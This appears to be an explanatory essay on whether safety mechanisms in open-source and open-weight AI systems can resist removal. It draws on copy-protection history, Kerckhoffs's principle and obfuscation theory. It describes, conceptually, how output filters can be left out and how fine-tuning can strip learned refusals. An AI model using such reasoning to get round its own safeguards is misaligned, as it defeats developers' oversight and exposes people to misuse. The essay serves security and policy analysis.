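# Whether Safety Mechanisms Survive When an AI System's Source Code Is Public

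## What a safeguard in open software is and what it would have to withstand

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, change and pass on to others. AI developers publish a good deal of their work this way, or nearly this way, and many build in safeguards, which are parts of a system meant to stop or mark uses the developer does not want. A picture generator may come with a filter that blanks out sexual images. A chat model may be trained to refuse requests for help with weapons. Some systems add a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a picture or text as machine-made.

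The person who wants to remove a safeguard may also be the person running the software. Software companies faced this problem long before AI. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) traces the field back to licence checks in computer games, which it describes as often feeble, and then to copy protection for digital media. Those companies at least kept their source code private, whereas a developer of open software gives users the safeguard's source code and permission to change it.

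### Programs, weights and copies

A program begins as source code, text in a programming language such as C or Python that a trained person can read and edit. For many languages, a tool called a compiler then translates the text into a compiled program, or binary, which is a long series of instructions for the processor. A user can run the binary without the source, but its instructions are hard for people to follow, so it is difficult to work out how the program works and even harder to change it. A user who also has the source can change the program by editing the text and compiling it again.

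A fork is a changed copy of a public project that somebody has published. Most forks fix bugs or add features and have nothing to do with safeguards. But once one skilled person has made a change and published it in a fork, everyone else can download it.

Besides code, an AI model has weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The models at issue are neural networks, and their behaviour depends on these weights. Ordinary code loads and runs the weights, but nobody wrote them line by line. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, and anyone can read it and reliably rebuild the binary from it. A large language model acquires its behaviour during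 training, often in ways that nobody can predict or explain, and even its makers have trouble repeating the process.

Someone who opens the weights of a chat model therefore finds numbers rather than a rule about refusals. The weights can still be changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data and usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. Fine-tuning is a routine tool that a law firm, for example, might use to fit a general model to its own kind of document.

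### What an open licence has to allow

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) is the reference text for ordinary programs. It sets ten conditions that distribution terms must meet before software counts as open source. Some of them directly concern safeguards, though nobody drafted them with safeguards in mind.

Clause 3 requires the licence to allow modified versions and to let people distribute them under the same terms as the original. It makes no exception for parts the author wants left unchanged, so a licence that permitted every change except to the content filter would not meet it.

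Clause 2 requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. It rules out source that the author has deliberately obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. According to the annotation, programs evolve only if people modify them, so modification has to be easy. A developer who published a project with only its safety filter obfuscated could not call the whole project open source.

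Clause 6 forbids a licence from excluding any field of use. Its examples are business and genetic research, and its stated purpose was to include commercial users. But the wording is general, so a licence also cannot ban using the software to make deceptive pictures.

Clause 4 of the definition lets an author require changed versions to carry a different name or version number. The annotation explains that users have a right to know who is responsible for the software they run. An author can therefore prevent a copy with the safeguard removed from using the original name, but cannot prevent anyone from making that copy.

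In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative applied these ideas to AI in its Open Source AI Definition. Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, described the definition as somewhat controversial from the start. It grants everyone the freedom to modify a system for any purpose, "including to change its output". Most safeguards on an AI system restrict its output, so this freedom leaves little room to protect them from modification. To qualify, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition contains no safety conditions. The Open Source Initiative explains that it neither enforces responsible practices nor prevents developers from following them, and it treats regulation as a separate matter.

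Many models that the press calls open source are open-weight models that do not meet this standard. Anyone can download their weights, but the code, data and licence may not be open. When volunteers tested existing models against the draft definition, EleutherAI's Pythia and AI2's OLMo passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms, or both.

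Critics think even the Initiative's official definition is too permissive. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Initiative rejects the comparison, arguing that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the data to modify a trained model.

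That dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to audit a model, but less to anyone who wants to alter one. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that open weights offer few of the advantages of open source, but he grants that people can run such models and train them further. The Open Source Initiative, in its own comparison, also concedes that outsiders can modify a model with only its weights, though it dismisses this as mostly "superficial fine-tuning". Even superficial fine-tuning acts on the weights that encode a learned refusal. It takes experiments to show whether it removes the refusal and what else it damages.

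### Security for the owner and against the owner

Most of this subject depends on a distinction drawn in a 2004 dispute over American rules against copying digital television. The Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, had pointed out that plenty of open-source programs provide security, and gave firewalls as its example. *Reply Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2004), a filing by a digital-rights group, answered that the studios had confused securing a computer for its owner with securing it against its owner.

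A firewall is a program that inspects network traffic and blocks connections the owner has not approved. Suppose Ana runs an open-source firewall at home. A remote intruder can read all of its code and may find a flaw there, but reading the code does not let him edit the copy on Ana's disk. Ana can edit that copy or switch it off whenever she likes. Switching it off would not be a failure of the firewall, because its purpose is to serve her.

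A program might instead be meant to stop Ana herself from copying a film or generating a fake photograph of her neighbour. It would then have to withstand the person using the computer, who has the program's files and source code. The firewall's good record against strangers is no evidence that this program could stop her.

EFF was a party to the dispute and argued for its own side, but it qualified its claim. Although it writes in one place that open-source software cannot be tamper-resistant in the way the rules demanded, elsewhere it says only that enforcing restrictions against an owner is "much harder" when the owner can modify the software. A footnote also allows an exception where the protection relies on a secret, such as an encryption key.

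The "owner" here is whoever controls the machine, who may not be the person using it. An employer, for example, can lock down a laptop against the employee who carries it. When a company runs an AI model on its own computers and filters the output, the filter protects the owner's interests, and the people trying to get round it are outsiders like Ana's intruder. If the company publishes the model and filter for download, the same code now restricts whoever controls the machine it runs on.

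Falcarin and colleagues tell designers of software protection to assume a "man-at-the-end" adversary, who has full access to the software and hardware and can examine, probe and modify both at will. They expect no program, however well protected, to survive unscathed for long under those conditions, and they put their hopes in protections that a vendor can keep renewing. This is expert judgement from the introduction to a magazine issue, not a measurement. It concerns protected software in general, including products whose vendors go to great lengths to hide how they work. Defenders are therefore in a poor position even when the source is secret, and publishing it makes their position worse.

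### Kerckhoffs's principle and the key it presupposes

A reader who knows some cryptography may object that good security should never depend on hiding the design, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines it to mean that the security of a cryptographic system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

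In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The second was that the system should not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He applied this to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, because an army that gave these to many officers risked losing them in any engagement. The key was to stay secret, and his third requirement was that the correspondents could change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the principle often forget this part.

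So the principle depends on a key that the attacker lacks. Open-source encryption meets that condition easily. Two people share a key, and without it the published program does not help an eavesdropper read their scrambled message.

A content filter on a downloaded image generator decides whether to show or withhold a picture, and it does so on a machine the user controls. The user has everything the filter needs to run. A developer could hide a key in the package, but the user would receive that too. EFF's footnote made the same point about television, where stations broadcast the signal unencrypted and the methods for decoding it were public, so a receiver contained no secret to protect. Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to think the image filter will hold. For the principle to apply, the developer would have to put a key somewhere the user cannot reach, inside a chip or on a remote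 computer.

### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

A safeguard resists tampering to the extent that removing it takes serious money, skill or time, or damages the rest of the system. Engineers tend to avoid the absolute term "tamper-proof". Smith (2011) writes in *Tamper Evidence* that marketing departments like to use it, while the people who build the devices regard it as merely an aspiration. For an AI model, damage to the rest of the system is an important part of the definition, because anyone can destroy a model's refusals by overwriting its weights with noise, but this also makes the model useless.

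Tamper evidence is a more modest property, which makes an alteration detectable but does not prevent it. Smith defines it for physical devices, where tampering should leave an irreversible change that a later inspection can find, and gives the security seal as an example but adds that seals are often easy to defeat. The nearest equivalent in software is code signing, in which the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who issued a file and that the file has not changed since. Anyone can then check a copy. The check helps only people who want to know whether the file was altered, such as a user who fears that a stranger has slipped something into a download, and a user who altered her own copy has no reason to run it.

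Commercial programs sometimes also respond to tampering. Falcarin and colleagues describe programs that test themselves for changes and then repair the damage, refuse to run, deliberately produce wrong results or alert the vendor. In an open-source program, the self-test is part of the source code, so the user may edit it too.

### Where an AI system's safeguards can sit

A developer has roughly four places to put a safeguard, and they differ in who controls the place after release.

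An external safeguard runs as separate code around the model. The usual example is a filter that checks each finished picture or reply and either passes it on or blocks it. When a developer publishes the whole system, users download this code in readable form, and the model works without it.

A trained-in safeguard, such as a learned refusal, exists only as a pattern in the model's weights. Every copy of the weights includes it, and users cannot delete it like a separate file because the same weights also encode the model's useful abilities. A user who wants to remove it must change the weights without ruining those abilities. Researchers are therefore trying to make this kind of safeguard resistant to tampering, since anyone can try to remove it by fine-tuning once the weights are released.

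Hardware can also enforce a safeguard. A manufacturer can build a device that checks signatures and runs only approved software, or one that sends a remote party a signed report of the software it is running, which is called attestation. These checks all assume that one component, called the root of trust, is trustworthy. It is usually a key or a piece of code fixed in the chip. The user of a locked device may still read and edit the source, but the device may not run the edited version. This arrangement supplies a key that the user lacks, provided that the chip keeps it secret.

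Finally, the developer can keep the safeguard on a server, alone or together with the model. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh treat this as a remote form of the man-at-the-end problem, in which users can tamper with the untrusted client but not with the trusted server. If the whole model stays on the server, its safeguards protect a machine that the developer owns, as Ana's firewall protects hers, and the model is no longer open-weight. If the developer publishes the model and keeps only the safeguard, whether the safeguard holds depends on whether the published model can work without the server.

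## The argument that public source makes safeguards removable

Security engineers had a simple argument against copy protection long before anyone applied it to AI. People who have a whole program on their own computer can run it without the part that restricts them. The argument depends on four premises:

- The user has everything the program needs to compute its answers.
- The program can compute those answers without the safeguard.
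- The user is able to run a changed copy.
- Nobody outside the user's machine can both detect a changed copy and withhold something it needs.

If all four hold, the user can get every answer the program is able to produce, including the ones the safeguard would have blocked.

A compiled program can satisfy all the premises, none of which requires public source code. But source makes it much easier to find where a safeguard joins the rest of the program, and an open licence adds permission to change the program and pass it on. *The battle between open source and DRM*, a blog essay about digital rights management (DRM, the locks that publishers put on music and films), therefore finds a "fundamental" incompatibility between the right to modify software and any DRM enforced even partly by software. It makes an exception only for DRM enforced entirely inside physically secured devices.

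### A planner and its filter

A program that plans routes for hobby drones might have two parts, a planner f and a filter g. The planner takes a user's request x and computes a path f(x) from take-off to landing. The filter compares that path with a map of airports. The program shows the path if g(f(x)) is "approve" and an error message otherwise.

The planner produces the path without using the filter, which runs afterward on the planner's result. Once the developer publishes the planner, anyone can run it on their own computer and read the path without running the filter.

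Improving the filter does not stop someone from running the planner without it. A filter that misses one forbidden path in a million is much better than one that misses a tenth of them for people who run the program as supplied, but the improvement makes no difference to someone who runs only the planner. Obfuscating the filter does not help either, because she does not need to understand code she will not run. A secret key inside the filter would be useless unless the planner also needed that key to work.

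In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), all at Microsoft, applied this reasoning to a proposal to put a detector in every computer that would check films and music for watermarks and block unlicensed copies. They judged a detector in software "largely meaningless", since a user could replace it with other software, and thought the same of detectors in the operating system.

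An attacker can also defeat a filter by finding a request or an answer that it wrongly approves, and a better filter makes this harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use, but it also reports that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. That extra effort hinders attackers who have to send requests to a company's server, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out.

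### Where each premise fails

| Placement of the safeguard | Premise that fails | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter published with the model | None | |
| Filter on a server, model published | None, if the model works alone | |
| Refusal trained into the weights | The program can compute its answers without the safeguard | Users can still change the weights |
| Device that runs only approved software | The user is able to run a changed copy | Applies only to that device |
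| Attestation to a remote party | Nobody outside can detect and withhold | The remote party must have something the user needs |
| Model and safeguard both on a server | The user has everything the program needs | The model is no longer open-weight |

If the published model works without the filter, moving the filter to a server adds no protection, because users can still run the model on its own.

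A refusal trained into a model has no separate g that someone could leave out, so the argument does not show that removing the refusal takes little effort. Experiments are needed to measure how much effort it takes.

A locked device can block edited software, but the user may have another computer that is unlocked and can run it. To prevent this, a developer would have to tie the model to particular secure hardware so that it runs nowhere else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss this as "hardware locking" in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They expect the specialised equipment to be a significant barrier, and think the method could at best help with safety in niche applications.

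External checks work best when the user wants something from whoever runs them. The operator of an online game can turn away a player with an altered copy, who then has nobody to play against. The drone planner works offline, so nobody can turn its user away.

A developer can also withhold part of the model through split deployment, in which some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers on small models can easily reconstruct a small withheld portion. Nobody yet knows how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden share grows. The two parts must also keep exchanging data, which slows the system down. Alternatively, the developer can publish the model in encrypted form and keep the sole ability to encrypt requests for it, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far below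 the size of current chat models. Casper and colleagues add in a footnote that neither arrangement is an open-weight release in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently.

### One removal serves everyone

The argument so far assumes that each user has to remove the safeguard herself, which most people could not do. Biddle and colleagues explained why this protects a publisher less than it seems to. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some fraction of users will always obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if copying is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link users. A protection system therefore has to withstand its most capable user, since everyone else can copy what that user releases.

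The idea predates 2002. The technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) welcomed the paper as persuasive but said that independent security experts had agreed on its claims for years. It pointed to Schneier, who had written in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* that any protection works against the average user but none works against the skilled attacker, who can then write a point-and-click tool for everybody else. Schneier (2001) made the same point in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, writing that "automation is more powerful than skill".

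Suppose an expert spends 40 hours removing a safeguard and publishes the result, and 10,000 people download it. The work comes to about 14 seconds per downloader. Making the safeguard twice as hard to remove raises that to only about 29 seconds. Extra difficulty therefore helps the developer little unless it deters everyone who is able and willing to remove the safeguard, or unless each user has to repeat the work.

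Designers of copy protection have tried to make attackers repeat their work on each copy. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what an attacker learns from one copy works on all the others. Their example is the scrambling system on DVDs. The code that defeated it spread on websites and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such code. An open-weight release has the same weakness, because every downloader normally receives an identical file, so a change that works on one copy works on all of them.

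Forks are in some ways even easier to distribute than pirated films. People who shared films risked prosecution, and courts had effectively closed Napster, an early music-sharing service that depended on a central index. The publisher of a fork is licensed to share it and can use an ordinary hosting site.

The darknet paper is an argument supported by examples, and it describes much of that argument as speculation. It also concedes that even a weak protection system is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups. How well a safeguard holds would then depend on how fast altered copies travel, and the paper calls for measurements of this. The argument also depends on demand for altered copies. Plenty of people want a free film, but far fewer may want a drone planner that routes flights over an airport, and a safeguard that nobody minds may never attract the one expert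 needed to remove it.

### The argument in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accepts the argument with little qualification. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on open-weight models says that malicious users can fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, undo its safety training or "remove parts of the code designed to prevent harmful uses". The last of these is the case of the planner and its filter. The report adds that release is irreversible, because nobody can recall existing copies.

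Casper and colleagues go further in their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. They call filters on a model's inputs and outputs "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". For that reason, they consider output filters to have no distinct bearing on open-weight models and leave them out of their list of open research problems. They treat the question as settled and focus on training data, tamper-resistant training and ways of tracing models after release. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors, also described external safeguards as trivial to disable.

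These documents are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report, sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the paper with Casper, who also worked on the other two. Their agreement shows what an influential group of researchers believes, but it does not amount to three separate findings. The overlap matters little for their conclusion about filters that run as separate code on the user's machine, since that follows from premises anyone can check. It matters more for their claims about trained-in safeguards, which depend on experiments.

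One can accept the argument without supporting restrictions on open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models when a company lets customers fine-tune them. It cites an attack that worked on both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. It concludes that restricting weights would block one way of removing safeguards without fixing the underlying weakness. The objection is fair for learned refusals but does not extend to external safeguards, because a company that keeps the model on its own servers can still filter the fine-tuned version's answers and close the customer's account.

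### What a removable safeguard still does

The drone filter may still prevent most of the accidents it was written to prevent, because a hobbyist who doesn't want to fly over a runway has no reason to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls external safeguards trivial to disable, but says that they help against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and that they give other developers something ready-made to build into products. A company that puts a published image generator into a children's app, for instance, will probably want the filter and won't have to write its own.

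This reply depends on people keeping the software's defaults, and there is some support for that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. The blog essay on DRM opposes restrictions but also acknowledges that most users do not recompile their tools. The Institute, however, describes the ratings in its overview of safeguards as its researchers' best guesses, and it does not report how many people leave a filter on.

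Redistribution weakens the part of the reply about skill, because once a fork without the filter is easy to find, a user only has to want it. People who want the safeguard, or have never thought about it, stay protected. Small obstacles can still matter to people with a passing curiosity about misuse. According to the safety report, model takedowns by hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face are a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

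Defenders of openness also argue that public code makes safeguards better, because outsiders can read a filter, find what it misses and send the author a fix. Bengio, Clare and colleagues agree that open release lets more people test a model, which makes it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system nearly as capable as the best of its day.

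Repairs of this kind make a filter harder to fool for everyone who runs it, including companies that use the open code on their own servers. They don't stop users from leaving the filter out. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for all its customers at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

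## What cryptographic theory proves about hiding code

The drone planner's user could leave out its filter because she could see where the filter joined the rest of the program. A developer might try to prevent this by scrambling the whole program so that nobody can find the join. Beyond making the code look confusing, cryptographers want a proof that no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time could extract what it hides.

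The hope of hiding how a program works goes back to the beginnings of public-key cryptography in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn an easily understood program into an incomprehensible one. Programmers developed many tricks for confusing readers, but there was little theory before *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), first presented at a conference in 2001.

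### Virtual black-box obfuscation

An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a scrambled version, O(P). Barak and colleagues set three conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- The size and running time of O(P) are at most polynomially larger than those of P. They may grow as the square or cube, for example, but not exponentially.
- O(P) is a "virtual black box". Anything that someone can compute efficiently from its code, she could also compute efficiently by feeding inputs to P and reading the outputs.

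Suppose a program answers "yes" to one long secret password and "no" to everything else. A stranger who can only type in guesses will almost certainly see nothing but "no". If the program is a virtual black box, she can learn no more from having its code than from guessing.

Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that, for every program P,

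|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(size of P) = 1]| ≤ α(size of P).

The attacker reads the scrambled code and answers yes or no, with 1 for yes. The simulator is given the size of P and can run P on inputs of its choice (the superscript denotes this access), but it never sees any code. A negligible function shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the program grows. If the two probabilities are always this close, the attacker has learned nothing from the code that she could not have learned from queries.

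Barak and colleagues restricted the attacker to yes-or-no answers to make the condition as weak as possible, because if no obfuscator can meet the weak condition, none can meet a stronger one.

### The impossibility proof

The proof uses two small programs, here called the vault and the tester. They share two secrets, a and b, each a random string of k bits.

- vault(x) = b if x = a, and k zeros otherwise
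- tester(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise

The tester takes another program as its input, runs it on a and checks whether the result is b.

Suppose Maya has the obfuscated code of both the vault and the tester. Without reading the code, she runs the tester with the vault as its input and gets 1. Obfuscation cannot change this result, because the obfuscated programs compute the same functions as the originals. If someone replaces the vault with a blank program that always returns zeros, the tester returns 0 unless b is all zeros, which has a probability of 1 in 2^k. Maya can tell a vault from a blank almost every time.

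Raj can use the same programs only as black boxes. When he types strings into the vault, he gets zeros unless he guesses a. He can also submit his own programs to the tester, but they would have to return b on input a, and he knows neither value. He cannot submit the vault itself, because he has no copy of its code. If k is 128, a billion guesses a second for a year would give him about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding a, so in practice he cannot tell a vault from a blank.

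Maya can thus answer a yes-or-no question that no simulator in Raj's position can, so the obfuscated programs are not virtual black boxes. Barak and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a program, unlike a black box, is a short description of a function that other programs can take as input.

The definition covers one program at a time, so Barak and colleagues merged the vault and the tester into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects which one runs. Anyone with the code can split it again and run the tester on the vault. This is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. But a circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates, accepts only inputs of a set length, and the obfuscated vault may be too long for the tester. They therefore redesigned the tester using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient obfuscator could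 itself be used to build one-way functions, so the proof that no efficient obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box needs no unproven assumption.

They also proved a stronger version, assuming that one-way functions exist. For a certain family of programs, anyone who has a program that computes the same function as the original can reconstruct the original's exact code, although queries alone reveal almost nothing about that code. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and the scrambled program is allowed to make occasional mistakes.

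### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it does not show that any particular safeguard is impossible to hide. Showing that for a content filter would require proving that the filter leaks its secrets the way the vault and tester do. Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived". *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024), which proposes a practical scrambling method, objects that Barak's group designed these functions to reveal their internal state, and that the programs people want to protect are unlikely to do so.

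Cryptographers can hide some simple programs, such as a password check. This is a point function, which gives a special answer on exactly one input. In *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*, Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues describe obfuscators for such functions as the first proven secure under common cryptographic assumptions. A filter that looks for exact matches with a few secret strings is not much more complicated than a point function, but one that judges whether a picture is sexual, or whether a paragraph helps someone build a weapon, computes something very different.

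The problem remains even for simple circuits. Barak and colleagues showed, under widely believed assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, that their counterexample fits into constant-depth threshold circuits, which have a fixed number of layers and whose units each check whether enough of their inputs are on, much like a simplified neural network. A general method for turning neural networks into virtual black boxes is therefore unlikely, although the result gives little information about any one trained model. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions but whose secret key anyone can compute from a program that uses it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a key is safe inside scrambled code just because the encryption scheme is secure.

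The theorem applies only to software, so hardware offers a way around it. For instance, *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) combined obfuscation with a trusted processor.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, which later became the main one. Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, concerns pairs of programs that have the same size and compute the same function. For any such pair P₁ and P₂, and any efficient attacker A,

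|Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(size of the programs).

One program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1, which gives the same results by different steps. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell which one the developer started from.

The vault and tester don't rule out iO, because iO doesn't require obfuscated code to reveal as little as a black box. If every program that computes a certain function exposes a secret, the obfuscated program can expose it too and still meet the definition. The definition also doesn't directly guarantee anything about programs that compute different functions.

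Even so, iO hides as much as any other method could. Suppose another obfuscator R hides a secret in program P. The developer can pad P with useless instructions until it is as long as R(P). The padded P and R(P) then have the same size and function, so their iO versions are indistinguishable. The iO version of R(P) cannot expose the secret, because anyone with R(P) could generate that version from it. The iO version of the padded P therefore hides the secret too. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Goldwasser and Rothblum with proving in 2007 that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to this "best-possible" obfuscation.

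An inefficient version of the obfuscator searches through all circuits of the same size as the original, in alphabetical order, and outputs the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent programs of the same size therefore become the same obfuscated circuit. The search takes far too long for any program of interest, and in 2001 nobody knew an efficient method.

### The constructions of 2013 and 2020

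Garg and colleagues published the first candidate obfuscator for general programs in 2013. It converts a program into a long sequence of matrices whose product determines the program's output. It then randomises the matrices and encodes them so that a user can multiply them and test the result without seeing their entries. The encoding relied on a new tool called a multilinear map, and other cryptographers soon found attacks on the available versions.

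One headline nevertheless suggested that the breakthrough could make software "unhackable". *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) reports that Amit Sahai, the article's main subject, commented on it to correct the resulting confusion.

The foundations became much firmer with *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four mathematical problems are hard enough:

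- SXDH, a problem about pairs of algebraic groups linked by a special multiplication.
- Learning with errors (LWE), which asks for the solution of linear equations when every equation contains a small random error.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), where most of the equations are exact but a small fraction are badly wrong.
- Predicting the output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

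The proof requires these problems to resist even attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially. Cryptographers had already studied all four for reasons unrelated to obfuscation, which is why the result was more convincing than the 2013 candidate. Like most results in cryptography, it still depends on unproven assumptions. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* describes new theoretical attacks on versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks they don't affect plain LWE, the version used in the theorem.

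### What obfuscation costs

Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful program this way. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the 2013 candidate and found it "far away from being practical". Part of the difficulty is scaling. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites an analysis of early constructions in which output size grew as the 10.92th power of the input formula's size, so doubling the formula would have made the output about 1,900 times larger. A later improvement reduced the exponent to 5, so doubling the formula makes the output 32 times larger.

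Communications of the ACM describes a test, published in 2016, that obfuscated a point function with an 80-bit input, a program not much more complicated than a password check. Obfuscating it took more than 10 gigabytes of memory, and running the obfuscated program took three minutes. The method used is now considered insecure. Sahai told the magazine that the overhead of the newer, better-founded scheme was too high to be worth estimating. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called that scheme an amazing theoretical result but "not even remotely close to being practical".

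Theoretical progress since then has been fast. In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park addressed one of the worst bottlenecks. Many schemes start from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else, and then convert it into iO. They estimate that their conversion is at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster than the earlier one, but they still describe iO as far from practical. The conversion now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time, and decryption takes up nearly all the rest. The security proof also relies on newer assumptions than the four from 2020, including one they introduce.

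Buterin wrote in June 2026 that cautious settings give expected running times "longer than the lifetime of the universe", as reported in Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*. The 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make iO practical, still lists obfuscation with 64 or more bits of input as a goal. Sixty-four bits is eight characters of English text, while a chat model takes thousands of words as input at a time and has billions of weights.

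Some researchers are trying an approach called local mixing, which requires less computation and repeatedly rewrites small pieces of a program. In *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*, a participant describes defeating one implementation in a public challenge. That result does not refute the approach, and Buterin still counts it among the leading candidates, but local mixing has not yet earned as much confidence as the 2020 construction.

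### Hiding a filter and keeping it

Hiding only the drone planner's filter would not stop users from running the planner without it, even if obfuscation were perfect and added no overhead. *Obfuscation Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Surreptitious Software*, lists extracting specific functionality from a program as a separate threat from understanding its algorithms.

The developer would do better to join the two parts before obfuscating them. The joined program takes a request, plans a route, checks it, and shows either the route or an error message. If it were a virtual black box, its code would reveal nothing beyond those routes and error messages, and no one could extract the unfiltered planner inside.

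That still might not be enough, because a user could ask for a route to a field beside the airport and draw the last 200 metres herself, find another planner, or write one. A proof that the safeguard cannot be removed would have to show that nobody can efficiently turn the released files into a program that keeps the useful answers and adds the blocked ones. This requires that the useful part not be available in a form that runs without the safeguard, and that the blocked answers be hard to work out from the permitted ones. Obfuscation can at best meet the first requirement.

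With iO in place of a virtual black box, the proof would also need to show that there is another program, equally long and with the same outputs, whose code does not expose the forbidden routes. Such a program might check the destination first and refuse before planning anything. If one exists, the iO version of the joined program would hide the forbidden routes too, since nobody could tell which of the two programs the developer had used. The developer need not know how to write the alternative. For a chat model with a filter on its replies, it is far from clear that an alternative exists. It would have to answer every permitted question as well as the original does without exposing the knowledge needed to answer the forbidden ones.

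Such a release would also give up most of what makes software open. Users could run and copy the joined program, but they could not study the planner, repair it or adapt it to a new kind of drone. For this reason, the Open Source Definition prohibits deliberately obfuscated source code. Publishing the planner's real source alongside the scrambled version would satisfy the definition, but it would also remove the protection.

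A refusal trained into a model's weights looks a little like the joined program, because the same weights produce both the refusal and the useful abilities. But training does not prove that the two are inseparable. An attacker may find it easy to change the weights to get the behavior they want without understanding how the weights work.

### Watermarks that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

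Barak and colleagues formally studied one kind of removal, that of a watermark from a program. A watermark is a hidden message that might identify the customer who bought a copy. A marking procedure uses a secret key to insert the message, and an extraction procedure uses the same key to read it. The marked program must compute exactly the same function as the original, and ordinary programs must almost never appear to contain a mark.

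The first definition of a hard-to-remove mark was demanding. Someone holding the marked program should have no better chance of producing an equivalent, unmarked program than someone who can only query it. This allows for very simple functions, which anyone can learn from queries and program from scratch. No efficient scheme meets the definition for all programs. The programs from the impossibility theorem are counterexamples, because anyone with a marked copy can reconstruct the original, unmarked source code.

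So they weakened the requirement greatly. The new version requires only that, for every efficient method of removing marks, there is some program and message on which the method fails a noticeable fraction of the time. Even this weaker requirement is incompatible with efficient iO, provided that the length of a marked program depends only on the length of the original, a natural condition that they add for the proof.

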